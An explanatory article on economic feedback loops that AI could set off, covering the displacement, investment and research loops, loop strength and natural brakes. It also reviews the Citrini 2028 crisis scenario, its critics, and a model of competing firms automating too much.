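# Feedback loops in AI-driven economies and what could stop them

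## What makes a feedback loop run away or settle down

A feedback loop is a chain of causes and effects that comes back to where it started. Savings in a bank account form one, because the interest they earn also earns interest. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly the large models that write text and computer code, could start such loops in the economy. Most of the disagreement concerns three possible loops.

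In the displacement loop, AI gets better or cheaper, so firms lay off workers whose tasks it can now do. Those workers spend less, and the firms that sell to them lose sales and profit. To protect their remaining profit, these firms replace more workers with AI. Part of the money they save on wages goes to AI companies, which use it to improve their models, and the better models make further layoffs possible.

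In the investment loop, a better AI model attracts paying customers. The company spends their payments, along with money from investors who expect more customers, on compute, the computing power it uses to train models, run them and test research ideas. More compute yields a better model, which earns more revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop at two scales: a whole economy can grow richer and put more of its income into compute, or a single company can grow and buy more chips.

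The research loop is narrower because it doesn't depend on customers. AI systems do part of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and searching for better training methods. Better methods produce more capable models on the same chips, and those models then do more of the next round of research, or do the same tasks better.

These loops share some links. When an insurer stops paying a claims clerk and pays an AI company for the same work, that change is part of both the displacement loop and the investment loop. The loops can also work against each other, because AI companies sell largely to firms, and those firms ultimately depend on customers who mostly live on wages.

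### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop strengthens the change that started it, and a balancing loop weakens that change. *Why Look for Feedback?*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives compound interest as an example of a reinforcing loop and body temperature as an example of a balancing one. Sweating cools a person who overheats, and shivering warms a person who gets too cold. A reinforcing loop can speed up a collapse as well as growth.

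Whether a loop is reinforcing or balancing depends on its number of reversals, the links in which more of one thing leads to less of the next. A loop with an even number of reversals is reinforcing, and one with an odd number is balancing. In the displacement loop, more AI leads to fewer jobs, fewer jobs to less spending, less spending to lower profits, and lower profits to more AI. Only the first and last links are reversals, so the loop is reinforcing. If the layoffs instead lower wages, companies have less reason to buy AI, and less AI leads to more jobs. This loop has one reversal, between AI and jobs, so it is balancing and works against the original change.

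Engineers call a reinforcing loop positive feedback and a balancing loop negative feedback, whether the result is good or bad. Outside engineering, "feedback" can also mean "helpful information or criticism", a sense Merriam-Webster dates to the 1940s, and most people now hear "negative feedback" as bad news. So when Fortune (2026) described a spiral of AI layoffs as a "negative feedback loop", the magazine meant a reinforcing loop with a harmful outcome, which an engineer would call positive feedback. The wording came from CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo about an economic crisis in 2028, which also described the loop as having "no natural brake". An engineer would find that description contradictory, since a negative feedback loop acts as a brake.

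### Loop strength

To judge how much damage a reinforcing loop can do, we need to know its strength, which is the size of a change after one trip round the loop relative to the size of the original change.

The standard example comes from the study of recessions and uses two terms. Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, governments and foreign buyers. When a carmaker cancels a new plant, aggregate demand falls by what the plant would have cost. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends. Someone who spends 60 cents of a one-dollar raise has a propensity of 0.6, and would also cut spending by 60 cents after losing a dollar of income.

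If spending falls by 100, the people who would have received that money lose 100 of income and, with a propensity to consume of 0.6, spend 60 less. That cuts other people's income by 60, so they spend 36 less. The next two falls are 21.6 and about 13, and most of the total fall has happened after these five rounds. The total, T, is the first 100 plus all the later rounds, which together equal 0.6T. So T = 100 + 0.6T, which gives T = 250. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Aggregate demand and the multiplier model* applies the same calculation to a €15 billion fall in investment, which leads to a further fall of €9 billion in the next round and a total fall of €37.5 billion. Economists call the ratio of total to initial change, here 2.5, the multiplier. According to the chapter, 2.5 is unrealistically large because taxes and imports drain off part of each round.

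Changing the strength changes the outcome very unevenly.

| Loop strength | First four rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100, 30, 9, 2.7 | 143 |
| 0.6 | 100, 60, 36, 21.6 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 100, 90, 81, 72.9 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | never settles |
| 1.2 | 100, 120, 144, 172.8 | never settles, and each round is larger |

A feedback loop settles only if its strength is below one. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes described the case where people spend the whole of any extra income, which is a strength of one, as having "no point of stability". Small differences in strength matter much more close to one. For an initial increase of 100, raising the strength from 0.3 to 0.35 adds about 11 to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 1,000. Anyone who estimates a strength near one with an ordinary margin of error has therefore learned little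 about whether the loop will settle or how large the total will be.

In their models of AI progress, Cunningham and colleagues calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of the links along each chain, then adding up the chains. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that a one per cent change in another causes. If a one per cent cut in the price of an AI service raises its use by two per cent, the elasticity of use with respect to price is two (ignoring the minus sign). Because every link is measured in percentages, they can multiply links between quantities as different as chips, research ideas and revenue. In these models, growth speeds up if the loop's strength is above one and slows down if it is below one.

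The same rule applies to the displacement loop and shows which link the loop depends on. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, as wages and benefits, rather than to owners of capital. Layoffs shift income from workers to owners, who tend to spend less of each extra dollar. In an invented example, workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 30. If a firm loses a dollar of sales and cuts its wage bill by 50 cents, its owners lose the other 50. Workers then spend 45 cents less and owners 15 cents less. Total spending falls by 60 cents, so this loop is as strong as the one in the example above.

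If AI allows the firm to cut $1.50 of wages for every dollar of lost sales, workers spend $1.35 less, while the owners, now 50 cents better off, spend 15 cents more. Spending falls by a further $1.20, so the loop has a strength of 1.2 and does not settle. On these figures, the tipping point is about $1.17 of wages cut for each dollar of lost sales. In an ordinary downturn, firms would struggle to cut that deeply because they need most of their staff to produce what they still sell, but the fear is that AI would let them. However, the calculation treats AI companies' profits like any other company's and leaves out those companies' spending on chips and buildings, which also adds to demand. It also holds wages, prices and interest rates constant.

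### Natural and deliberate brakes

A natural brake is a balancing response that arises from prices, wages, interest rates, scarce inputs or diminishing returns, without anyone deciding to stop the process. It can make a loop settle without cancelling it. Reducing the loop's strength from 1.2 to 0.9 is enough, although a lot of harm can still happen first. Six possible natural brakes matter for AI.

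Most economists' accounts start with wages, and they usually use the task model. It treats production as a list of tasks, each of which goes to labour or machines, whichever is cheaper. In an accounts office, for example, software might match invoices to payments while a clerk telephones customers who have not paid. When layoffs push wages down, it becomes cheaper to give some tasks back to people, and automation slows. But lower wages also reduce spending by people who still have jobs, which weakens this brake. The brake fails for any task where the cost of the machine falls faster than the wage.

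Falling prices could also help the loop settle down. If AI lowers costs and firms compete, goods get cheaper and the same pay buys more. The multiplier sum above excludes this response by assumption. CORE Econ notes that in its model, firms cut production when demand falls and leave their prices unchanged. But falling prices also increase the real burden of households' existing debts.

Interest rates can restrain two of the loops, one by falling and the other by rising. When spending is weak, fewer people want to borrow, so rates fall and buying a house or building a factory becomes attractive again. CitriniResearch describes ordinary recessions as correcting themselves partly in this way, with too much construction leading to a slowdown, then lower rates, then new construction. When the investment loop is running hard, AI companies borrow heavily, and rates may rise until the next data centre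 no longer looks worth building. In a slump caused by AI, low rates would help house builders but would also make it cheaper to finance more AI.

Scarce compute and power mainly affect the investment and research loops. Chips come from a few factories, and data centres need electricity that grids may take years to supply. How much such a shortage limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If AI researchers become one per cent cheaper relative to chips, and laboratories respond by raising the ratio of researchers to chips by only half a per cent, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input limits output, so a laboratory could run a million automated researchers and still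 wait for chips to test their ideas. When it is above one, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Cunningham and colleagues also list human labour and data as possible bottlenecks.

Returns can diminish even when nothing is in short supply. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements early, so each later gain takes more effort and the research loop weakens as it runs. Some methods also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best double its speed, whether a person or an AI rewrites it.

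Finally, new kinds of work can slow the displacement loop. Technology that removes some tasks can create others that people do better than machines, which raises demand for labour. Economists call this rise "reinstatement". A hospital that lets AI read its scans might see more patients and hire people to explain the results to them. Reinstatement is the slowest of these brakes, and the hardest to predict because nobody can list the new jobs in advance.

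Deliberate brakes are decisions to slow a loop. A government can tax AI profits and pay the money to people out of work, or raise public spending to replace lost demand, and an AI company can pause the training of a new model. These steps can be powerful, but people have to see the problem and agree to act in time. Someone can therefore claim that a loop has no natural brake and still think governments could stop it.

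The border between the two kinds is not always clear. Central banks set short-term interest rates by decision, but longer-term rates move with the market for borrowing. Unemployment benefit is set by law, yet it pays out in a slump without a new vote. The benefit can matter a great deal. Keynes reckoned that the multiplier might be about 5 in an economy with little foreign trade, where payments to the unemployed came out of other consumers' spending. With substantial trade and unemployment relief financed by government borrowing, he thought it could drop to 2 or 3. That would cut the loop strength from 0.8 to between 0.5 and 0.67. Part of that reduction comes from imports, which only move the loss to another country, so they do not help if the same shock hits every country together.

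### Three different claims

Arguments about AI and the economy often conflate three claims: that a loop exists, that it is strong, and that it has no brake. An epidemic shows how these claims differ. Infected people infect others, so a reinforcing loop exists. Whether the outbreak grows depends on the loop's strength, which is the number of people each case infects. The CDC also uses infection to illustrate a brake, since the disease runs out of people who can still catch it.

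To show that a feedback loop exists, one only has to show that each link points in the right direction. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably show feedback effects, and that AI has done so for a long time. Measuring the loop's strength requires measuring every link, because a single weak one can pull the product of their strengths below one.

A loop has no brake if nothing reduces its strength as the process goes on. Such a loop can still settle down. The loop that returns 60 for every 100 has no brake, yet its total levels off at 250. A loop of strength 1.2 may have an effective brake but keep growing for the ten years the brake takes to work. A loop runs away only if its strength is at least one and its brakes are too weak or too slow to bring it down. An argument that a loop will run away therefore has to consider each response that could reduce its strength.

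## The Citrini scenario of February 2026 and its critics

On Sunday 22 February 2026, CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm, published the fictional memo about a loop with "no natural brake" on the newsletter site Substack, in an essay titled "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, the firm's founder, James van Geelen, is a former Los Angeles paramedic who became the site's top finance writer. Alap Shah, of the company LOTUS, contributed the idea. In the preface, the authors call the essay "a scenario, not a prediction" and hope it will prepare readers for unlikely but severe outcomes.

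The scenario is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028. In it, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The crisis happened because AI worked as well as its makers hoped.

On the Monday after publication, shares in several companies the memo mentions fell sharply. CNN, quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026), reported losses of 7.2% for American Express, 6.6% for the delivery company DoorDash and 8.89% for the investment firm KKR. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

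Investors had other worries that week, including new US tariffs. IBM fell 13% in its worst day since 2000, according to press figures in Thompson (2026), *Nobody Knows Anything*. But *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), links that fall to an announcement by the AI company Anthropic that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. Software shares were already about a third below their peak of the previous year, while the S&P 500 was almost where it had ended 2025, according to The Economist's figures in Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. The fall in DoorDash's shares is better evidence that the memo itself moved prices. Smith points out that rivals could have copied DoorDash's app long before AI, and he suspects that traders read the memo and sold the shares it mentioned.

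### From layoffs to a financial crisis

The trouble in the memo begins with software. AI coding tools improve so much in late 2025 that a competent programmer can rebuild the core of a rented business program in weeks. Customers threaten to do this in negotiations, and one of them gets a 30% discount. ServiceNow, a real company, charges for each person who uses its software, so clients that cut 15% of their staff also cancel 15% of their licences. In the memo, ServiceNow then lays off 15% of its own workers and spends the savings on AI. CitriniResearch calls each such decision rational and the combined result "catastrophic". Economists have since built formal models of this problem.

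In the scenario, the next companies to suffer are those that profit from their customers' lack of time or patience. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, compare every delivery app, look for a cheaper insurer each year and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments. DoorDash loses its drivers to dozens of new apps that pass almost the whole delivery fee on to them.

Many people who lose office jobs find other work at much lower pay. The memo's example is a product manager who earned $180,000 a year and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. So many people make this move that pay also falls for those who were already driving. Professionals who still have jobs save more because they fear they will be next.

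CitriniResearch expects these losses to hit spending unusually hard because the top 10% of earners account for more than half of all US consumer spending. In its scenario, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. The cut is also delayed, since high earners can live on their savings for two or three quarters.

The losses then reach lenders. Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make to companies in place of banks, exceeds $2.5 trillion by 2026. Much of it paid for buyouts of software companies whose subscription income looked safe. In the memo, the customer-service company Zendesk defaults after AI agents take over its work, and its lenders value a $5 billion loan at 58 cents on the dollar. Ordinary savers bear part of the loss, because firms such as Apollo and KKR own life insurers and have put annuity holders' money into these loans.

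CitriniResearch's larger fear is the $13 trillion US mortgage market. Before the 2008 crisis, banks lent to people who could not afford their homes. The borrowers in the memo have excellent credit scores and made 20% down payments, but they no longer earn the salaries on which the banks based the loans. Many keep up their payments by cutting other spending. By June 2028 house prices have fallen 11% in San Francisco, though missed payments nationwide are still well below 2008 levels. CitriniResearch therefore treats a full mortgage crisis as a possibility for later that year, which could bring the fall in shares to 57%.

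### Following the lost wages

CitriniResearch addresses the objection that falling demand should slow spending on AI. A company can postpone a new factory when sales are poor, but in the memo, companies buy AI to replace a running cost. For example, a firm that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI moves to $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million, so poor sales give it more reason to switch.

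This removes one possible brake, since a slump need not reduce orders for AI. But the firm can fund AI this way only until it has no wages left to cut. It gave up two dollars of wages for each extra dollar it spent on AI, and at that rate its AI budget cannot pass $55 million. If it loses customers along the way, it also needs less work done, whether by people or machines.

The example also leaves out what happens to the $30 million that employees no longer receive. Half of it goes to the AI supplier. The firm keeps the other half as profit, or passes it on to customers if competition forces it to cut prices. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 30 cents. If the former employees find no other income, they spend $27 million less. How much other spending replaces this depends on what the supplier does with its share and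 how much the firm cuts prices.

| The AI supplier's $15M | The firm's $15M | Spending that comes back | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends it on staff, chips and power | Keeps it as profit | $19.5M | −$7.5M |
| Spends it on staff, chips and power | Cuts its prices | $28.5M | +$1.5M |
| Keeps it as profit | Keeps it as profit | $9M | −$18M |
| Keeps it as profit | Cuts its prices | $18M | −$9M |

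The table values all purchases at the old prices, assumes that customers spend 90 cents of every dollar that lower prices save them, and stops after one round. Most importantly, it leaves out what owners do with the money they don't spend. In the third row, the owners save $21 million where the workers used to save $3 million, so total saving rises by $18 million, exactly as much as spending falls. If someone borrows that $18 million to build houses or a data centre, the shortfall disappears.

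Total demand therefore falls only if three things happen together. The people who receive the money must save more of it than the workers did. The extra saving must not pay for new investment, even after interest rates fall. And the government must spend too little to fill the gap. A single country can also lose demand to others. When an American AI company buys chips made in Taiwan, it adds to demand there, and in the memo Taiwan and South Korea do very well.

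### "Ghost GDP" and the accounting objection

The Citrini scenario uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts "but never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a group of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. Demand is missing because machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

But the machines have owners and suppliers who do spend money. Statisticians can measure gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, in two ways. They can add up spending by households, firms, government and foreign buyers, minus imports, or add up the income from production, mostly wages and profits. The totals must match, apart from measurement errors, because every purchase is income for somebody.

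Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, uses this rule against the memo. In the memo, labour's share of GDP falls from 56% to 46% between 2024 and 2028. The lost ten points go to owners of capital, who consume some of the money and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. The memo itself has large cloud companies investing hundreds of billions in data centres. Albrecht concludes that GDP cannot rise while every kind of spending falls. *The Citrini effect* (2026) makes a similar point about the memo's growth figures, arguing that GDP would shrink rather than surge if the winners hoarded their AI profits. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), asks where the AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford to buy anything.

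The objection refutes Ghost GDP as a literal description. It is much weaker against the prediction of a recession, because income equals spending in recessions too. When people try to buy less than firms produce, unsold goods pile up, firms cut production, and income falls until it matches the lower spending. The memo's scenario includes some of this, with output booming in 2026 and real GDP shrinking by mid-2027. But CitriniResearch writes of 2028 that "the output is still there", which is hard to reconcile with firms cutting production as spending falls.

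Albrecht's reply also depends on the size of the investment boom. Frank Flight's reply to the memo for the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) puts AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. That implies a GDP of about $32.5 trillion, so ten points of GDP is $3.25 trillion a year. At the invented spending rates above, moving this sum from workers to owners would cut consumption by almost $2 trillion. In the memo, cloud companies invest at most $800 billion a year, $150 billion more than Flight's figure for 2026. That increase would replace less than a tenth of the lost consumption. Lower prices, investment elsewhere, interest rates and public budgets would have to make up the rest. The result would change if owners spent much more than 30 cents of each dollar, but nobody in this debate has measured how much they spend.

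### Slow adoption and costly compute

Flight's main argument is about the speed of adoption. He accepts that AI might help to improve itself, but argues that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption". New technologies have usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Adoption is slow while the technology is expensive, speeds up as costs fall, and slows again when the remaining customers have less to gain. Companies also have to reorganise their work, and regulators may step in.

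Flight reasons that if AI were about to displace office workers on a large scale, more people would already be using it for work every day. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks working-age Americans how often they use generative AI, he found that the share who did so daily was "unexpectedly stable". Advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed were up 11% from a year earlier. Unemployment was 4.28%, and building data centres seemed to be raising employment in construction.

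These figures are good evidence that mass displacement had not begun by February 2026. They are weaker evidence about the scenario, because its first clear drop in job openings comes in October 2026. National averages can also miss trouble in one industry. In *The Convergence Problem*, Daly expects companies to automate back offices quickly and regulated decisions slowly. He doubts the scenario as a whole but warns that "a slow average can hide fast local collapses", and that financial contagion often starts this way.

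Flight also argues that the price of compute would naturally limit how much office work AI replaces. Replacement on the memo's scale would take many times more compute than companies use now, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once the compute for a task costs more than a person's time, companies would stop replacing the person with AI.

The strength of this brake depends on the gap between what the agent and the worker cost. In the memo, an AI agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. The manager cost $15,000 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold before the company had reason to hire her back. CitriniResearch doesn't explain how it arrived at $200. If doing the whole job took 20 times as much compute as $200 buys, the agent would cost $4,000 a month, and a rise of less than fourfold would be enough. The brake also weakens over time,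 because high prices encourage companies to build more chip factories and data centres. So far, though, Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported in May that demand from AI had been pushing up prices for two years, including those of memory chips.

Flight argues that a technology which lowers costs affects demand like any other gain in productivity. Prices fall and buying power rises, or profits rise and firms have more to invest. Even if labour's share of income collapsed, owners of capital would still spend, invest or pay tax on part of their gains. He lists five conditions for a lasting fall in demand: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response from governments, almost no new investment to absorb the savings, and no limit on the growth of compute.

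The second condition seems too strict. In the table above, total spending falls in three of the four cases after a single firm cuts 30% of its wage bill. The outcome depends on how quickly incomes fall compared with how quickly prices, investment and policy respond, and a fast change in a few well-paid occupations could reduce incomes before those responses take effect. Near-total replacement would be necessary only if those responses worked almost at once.

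Flight ends with Keynes's 1930 prediction of a 15-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity rose much as Keynes expected, but people bought more instead of working far less. Flight concludes that human wants keep growing, and expects AI to assist many workers, as Microsoft Office did. The Keynes example is good evidence that people won't run out of things to buy, but CitriniResearch worries that they won't have the income to pay for them.

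### Who owes the money

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, argues that the disruption the memo describes is possible but that its macroeconomics is wrong. He accepts that investors and workers who lose out to AI will spend less. But he argues that if AI raises productivity a lot, prices will fall, and everyone else will spend more because their income buys more. He points out that streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a general crisis. The technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended.

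Krugman unfairly writes that the memo did not stress the replacement of workers, when layoffs are central to its loop. But his argument about prices also applies to layoffs, with one exception that he names. If the losers carried a lot of debt, they might have to cut their spending by much more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence of this.

The memo's chapters on private credit and mortgages describe such a case. Suppose the product manager owes $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year, on her house. Her pay as a driver is only $45,000 a year, so she has to sell the house or default. A renter with the same pay could move somewhere cheaper. Falling prices help most people in Krugman's account, but they make debts like hers harder to repay. They therefore both help and hurt Cowen's reply, which relies partly on the Pigou effect, the extra spending by people with savings when falling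 prices make their money worth more.

Data on how much people whose jobs AI might take owe, and how much they have saved, could settle the disagreement. CitriniResearch gives only the totals for the mortgage and private-credit markets. Smith also complains that the memo has no explicit economic model, so readers cannot see which assumptions cause the crash. He finds two routes to a crash "vaguely plausible", including a financial crisis that begins with failing business models, but thinks neither is likely. According to Daly, Mike Konczal examined the criticisms about the distribution of income using DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, which simulate how households, firms and policymakers react to a shock over time.

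In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro asks readers to imagine a couple who both keep their jobs, as most workers do even in the memo. He finds it implausible that a rise in productivity would cause a crash in such an economy. The memo's employed professionals, however, have seen colleagues dismissed and expect to lose their own jobs, so they save more while still being paid. It is uncertain whether real households would do this, but without this extra saving the memo's fall in spending would be much smaller.

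Some economists have given the scenario more support. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes how automation could shrink an economy if income moves from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners who already have almost everything they want. This gives a reason for the low spending rate in the table. It also weakens Krugman's argument, because the owners would not buy much more however far prices fell. Imas presents this as a possibility, and the economy would shrink only if the owners' savings went uninvested.

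Others have defended the memo's view of wages. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the analyst Paul Kedrosky draws a parallel with the Engels' pause in the early Industrial Revolution, when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute also found that US profits had recently been rising relative to wages. This makes a long fall in labour's share easier to believe, but it does not support the prediction of a crash, because the British economy kept growing during the Engels' pause.

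The outcome depends heavily on prices. Bloch (2026), in a rival scenario called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, copies the memo's format and date but reports 3.1% unemployment and an S&P 500 above 12,000. Wages barely rise in his version, but prices fall so far that the typical household can buy 18% more than in 2025. Bloch assumes competition passes the savings from AI on to customers, as in the table's rows with price cuts, while CitriniResearch assumes owners keep most of the savings. Bloch's assumption fits the memo better, since AI competition pushes down software prices and delivery fees there too.

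### Interest rates and public spending

When demand is weak, borrowing costs fall naturally, and a central bank can lower them further by cutting its interest rate. CitriniResearch argues that this would calm financial markets but not repair the rest of the economy, because an AI agent would still be cheaper than a product manager even at an interest rate of zero.

That is true of her old job, but the displacement loop depends on falling sales, which push other firms to automate. If cheaper loans persuade enough people to build and buy, sales across the economy hold up and firms are under less pressure to automate, even if she never earns $180,000 again. Rate cuts could therefore weaken the loop and still leave her much poorer, but the memo treats these two problems as one.

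Central banks cannot cut rates far below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend. If rates reach their floor and people still hoard their money, the economy is in a liquidity trap. Cowen replies that such a trap requires very poor investment prospects, which an economy full of new technology is unlikely to have. Rates in the memo's scenario are also not close to the floor, at least early on. The yield on ten-year US government bonds falls from 4.3% to 3.2% over the winter of 2026–27, so investors evidently do not expect a decade of near-zero rates.

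Rising prices could be a more immediate obstacle. The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics describes AI as adding to cost pressures now, before much of the hoped-for productivity gain has arrived. The largest AI firms committed roughly $300 billion to chips, power and specialised workers in 2025, and they spent heavily again in early 2026. If AI began to cost many people their jobs while this construction boom was still raising prices, a central bank would have to choose between cutting rates to help the unemployed and keeping them high to contain inflation. It cannot lower rates for office workers alone. In the memo, prices are falling, so the central bank has no such conflict.

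If prices fall because AI lowers production costs, the economy may need no help, but if they fall because people are buying less, it needs a lot. A central bank with a 2% inflation target would be under pressure to cut rates in both cases. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, discussed this problem in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). In a paper on AI and monetary policy, Lenzu expects AI to influence how strongly spending responds to rate changes, as well as the natural rate of interest, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows. A higher natural rate would give a central bank more room to cut rates in a slump.

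Public spending can help people whom cheap loans cannot, because an unemployed driver with a mortgage needs income more than another loan. But the US government raises most of its money from people's pay, so in the memo's scenario its receipts run 12% below forecast just as more people need help. Politicians argue over two fictional bills. One would pay displaced workers with borrowed money and a tax on AI use, and the other would give the public a claim on AI profits.

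Several critics think the tax problem can be solved. *Citrini's Scenario Is a Great but Deeply Flawed Thought*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that if AI makes the country richer, the government can tax the new income. A commenter there answers that AI output can escape tax more easily than wages can. Borrowing could cover the shortfall until the new taxes come in, and CitriniResearch concedes that the US, which prints its own currency, would not default. The rough calculation above puts lost consumption at almost $2 trillion, or 6% of GDP. According to the memo, the government ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the Covid pandemic, though people expected those to be temporary. Josh Bivens, in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, sees little evidence so far that displacement by AI calls for special policies.

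Even a government with enough money could act too late. The pandemic closed businesses everywhere within weeks, and nobody needed statistics to see it. In the memo, well-paid workers live on their savings for two or three quarters, which hides the damage, and Congress is still debating the two bills a year after the recession began.

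## Why competing firms might automate too much

In the Citrini scenario, companies keep replacing staff while their own customers run out of money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a small mathematical model in *The AI Layoff Trap* and concluded that foreseeing this outcome would not be enough to stop companies. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps everything it saves, but other firms lose most of the sales that the worker's pay had supported. Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on others an externality, and this one is a demand externality because it works through customers' spending.

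### The model

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm has a fixed number of tasks, with one worker on each, and pays a wage w per task. AI can do a task for c, so each automated task saves the firm s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share a of its tasks, integrating the next one costs k × a, so a larger k makes automation harder.

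Workers spend a share λ (lambda) of their income on the sector's product. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η (eta) of their old wage w from new work or benefits. The firms' owners spend nothing in the sector, and buyers from elsewhere spend a fixed amount. Each automated task therefore reduces spending by d = λ(1 − η)w. Output stays the same whoever does the work, so lower spending reduces the price, and all N firms lose equally. The firm that automated the task loses only d/N.

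A firm keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost as much as the firm would gain from it. That happens when k × a = s − d/N, so each firm automates a share (s − d/N)/k of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss, d, and stop at (s − d)/k. The two shares differ by d(1 − 1/N)/k, as long as neither reaches 0 or 100%.

The single firm's formula doesn't depend on what its rivals do. A firm that holds back still loses sales when others lay people off, and it also gives up its own savings. Automating is therefore what game theorists call a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, so firms automate even if they foresee the lost sales.

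In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of the wage, λ is 0.5 and η is 0.3. If the wage is $100 per task, automating a task saves $70 and removes $35 of spending. If k is $100, the task at the 35% mark costs $35 to integrate and the task at the 70% mark costs $70. With very many firms, each bears almost none of the lost sales, so each automates 70% of its tasks, although together they would do best to stop at 35%. In the table, buyers from elsewhere are also assumed to spend $50 per task, just enough for firms to break even before AI arrives.

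| Tasks automated | Workers' income per task | Sales per task | Costs per task | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 35% | $75.50 | $87.75 | $81.62 | $6.13 |
| 70% | $51 | $75.50 | $75.50 | $0 |

At 70% automation, firms have cut their costs by almost a quarter but earn nothing extra, because sales have fallen by the same amount. The two amounts match only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If AI cost $10 per task, firms would automate 90% of their tasks and earn an extra $9, though they could have earned an extra $15 by stopping at 55%. If it cost $50, they would automate half their tasks and lose $5. Workers would prefer less automation in every case. Even at 35%, the best level for owners in the first example, workers lose almost a quarter of their income.

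### More rivals and better AI

A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales from its layoffs, so it would automate 35% of its tasks. Two competing firms would each automate 52.5%, and ten would each automate 66.5%. Competition spreads the lost sales from each layoff so thinly across firms that none has much reason to avoid the layoff, even though economists usually expect competition to protect customers.

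In Boston University's press release on the paper, *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* (Business Wire), Tsoukalas says that the pull towards automation grows "as AI gets cheaper and more capable". Cheaper AI leads competing firms to automate more, but firms acting together would also automate more. The gap between the two is 35 percentage points whether AI costs $10 or $30.

More capable AI widens the gap between the automation rate that competing firms choose and the best joint rate. Suppose an automated task produces 50% more than a worker did. A firm that automates more than its rivals can take a larger share of customers' spending. Since all firms try this, nobody's share changes, but each automates about 93% of its tasks, while the best joint rate remains 35%. The paper calculates that joint rate from wages and profits in money terms, and acknowledges that this leaves out the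 benefit of cheaper goods.

AI could also become easier to integrate. If k fell from $100 to $70, competing firms would automate everything, although the best joint rate would be 50%. If k fell to $35, firms would automate everything even if they decided together. The trap would disappear because owners as a group would gain from the layoffs, but workers would lose 70% of their income.

In the most extreme version of the model, k is zero and every firm replaces its entire workforce, although all of them would earn more if none did. This prisoner's dilemma arises only if automating a task saves less than it removes in spending. With the same λ and η, AI would have to cost more than $65 for every $100 of wages it replaces. The AI agent in the Citrini memo costs little more than 1% of the salary it replaces. At that price, the dilemma would arise only if workers spent nearly all their income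 in the sector and recovered almost none of their lost pay.

### Wages, new firms and owners' spending

Falling wages limit automation in this model too, because they reduce how much firms save by automating. In one example with seven firms, the wage falls by half a point for every point of automation. The firms automate 44% of their tasks, compared with 65% at a fixed wage. The falling wage also narrows the gap between the level they choose and the level that would be best for them jointly, from 30 points to 18.

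Falling wages greatly reduce layoffs but do little for demand, because people who keep their jobs earn 22% less. Workers' total income ends up at roughly 54% of its starting level whether or not wages fall. Falling wages would stop automation altogether only if they reached the cost of the AI. This version of the model has no new tasks for people to move into, which economists usually count on in the long run.

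Lower profits also discourage new firms from entering, and with fewer rivals each firm takes more of the lost sales into account. This is rarely enough to prevent excessive automation. Across a wide range of values, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that enough firms entered to make automation excessive in over 94% of the cases that met their conditions. When integration costs nothing, the threat of automation can itself keep competitors out, because one more entrant would push every firm into full automation and the newcomer could not recover the cost of entering.

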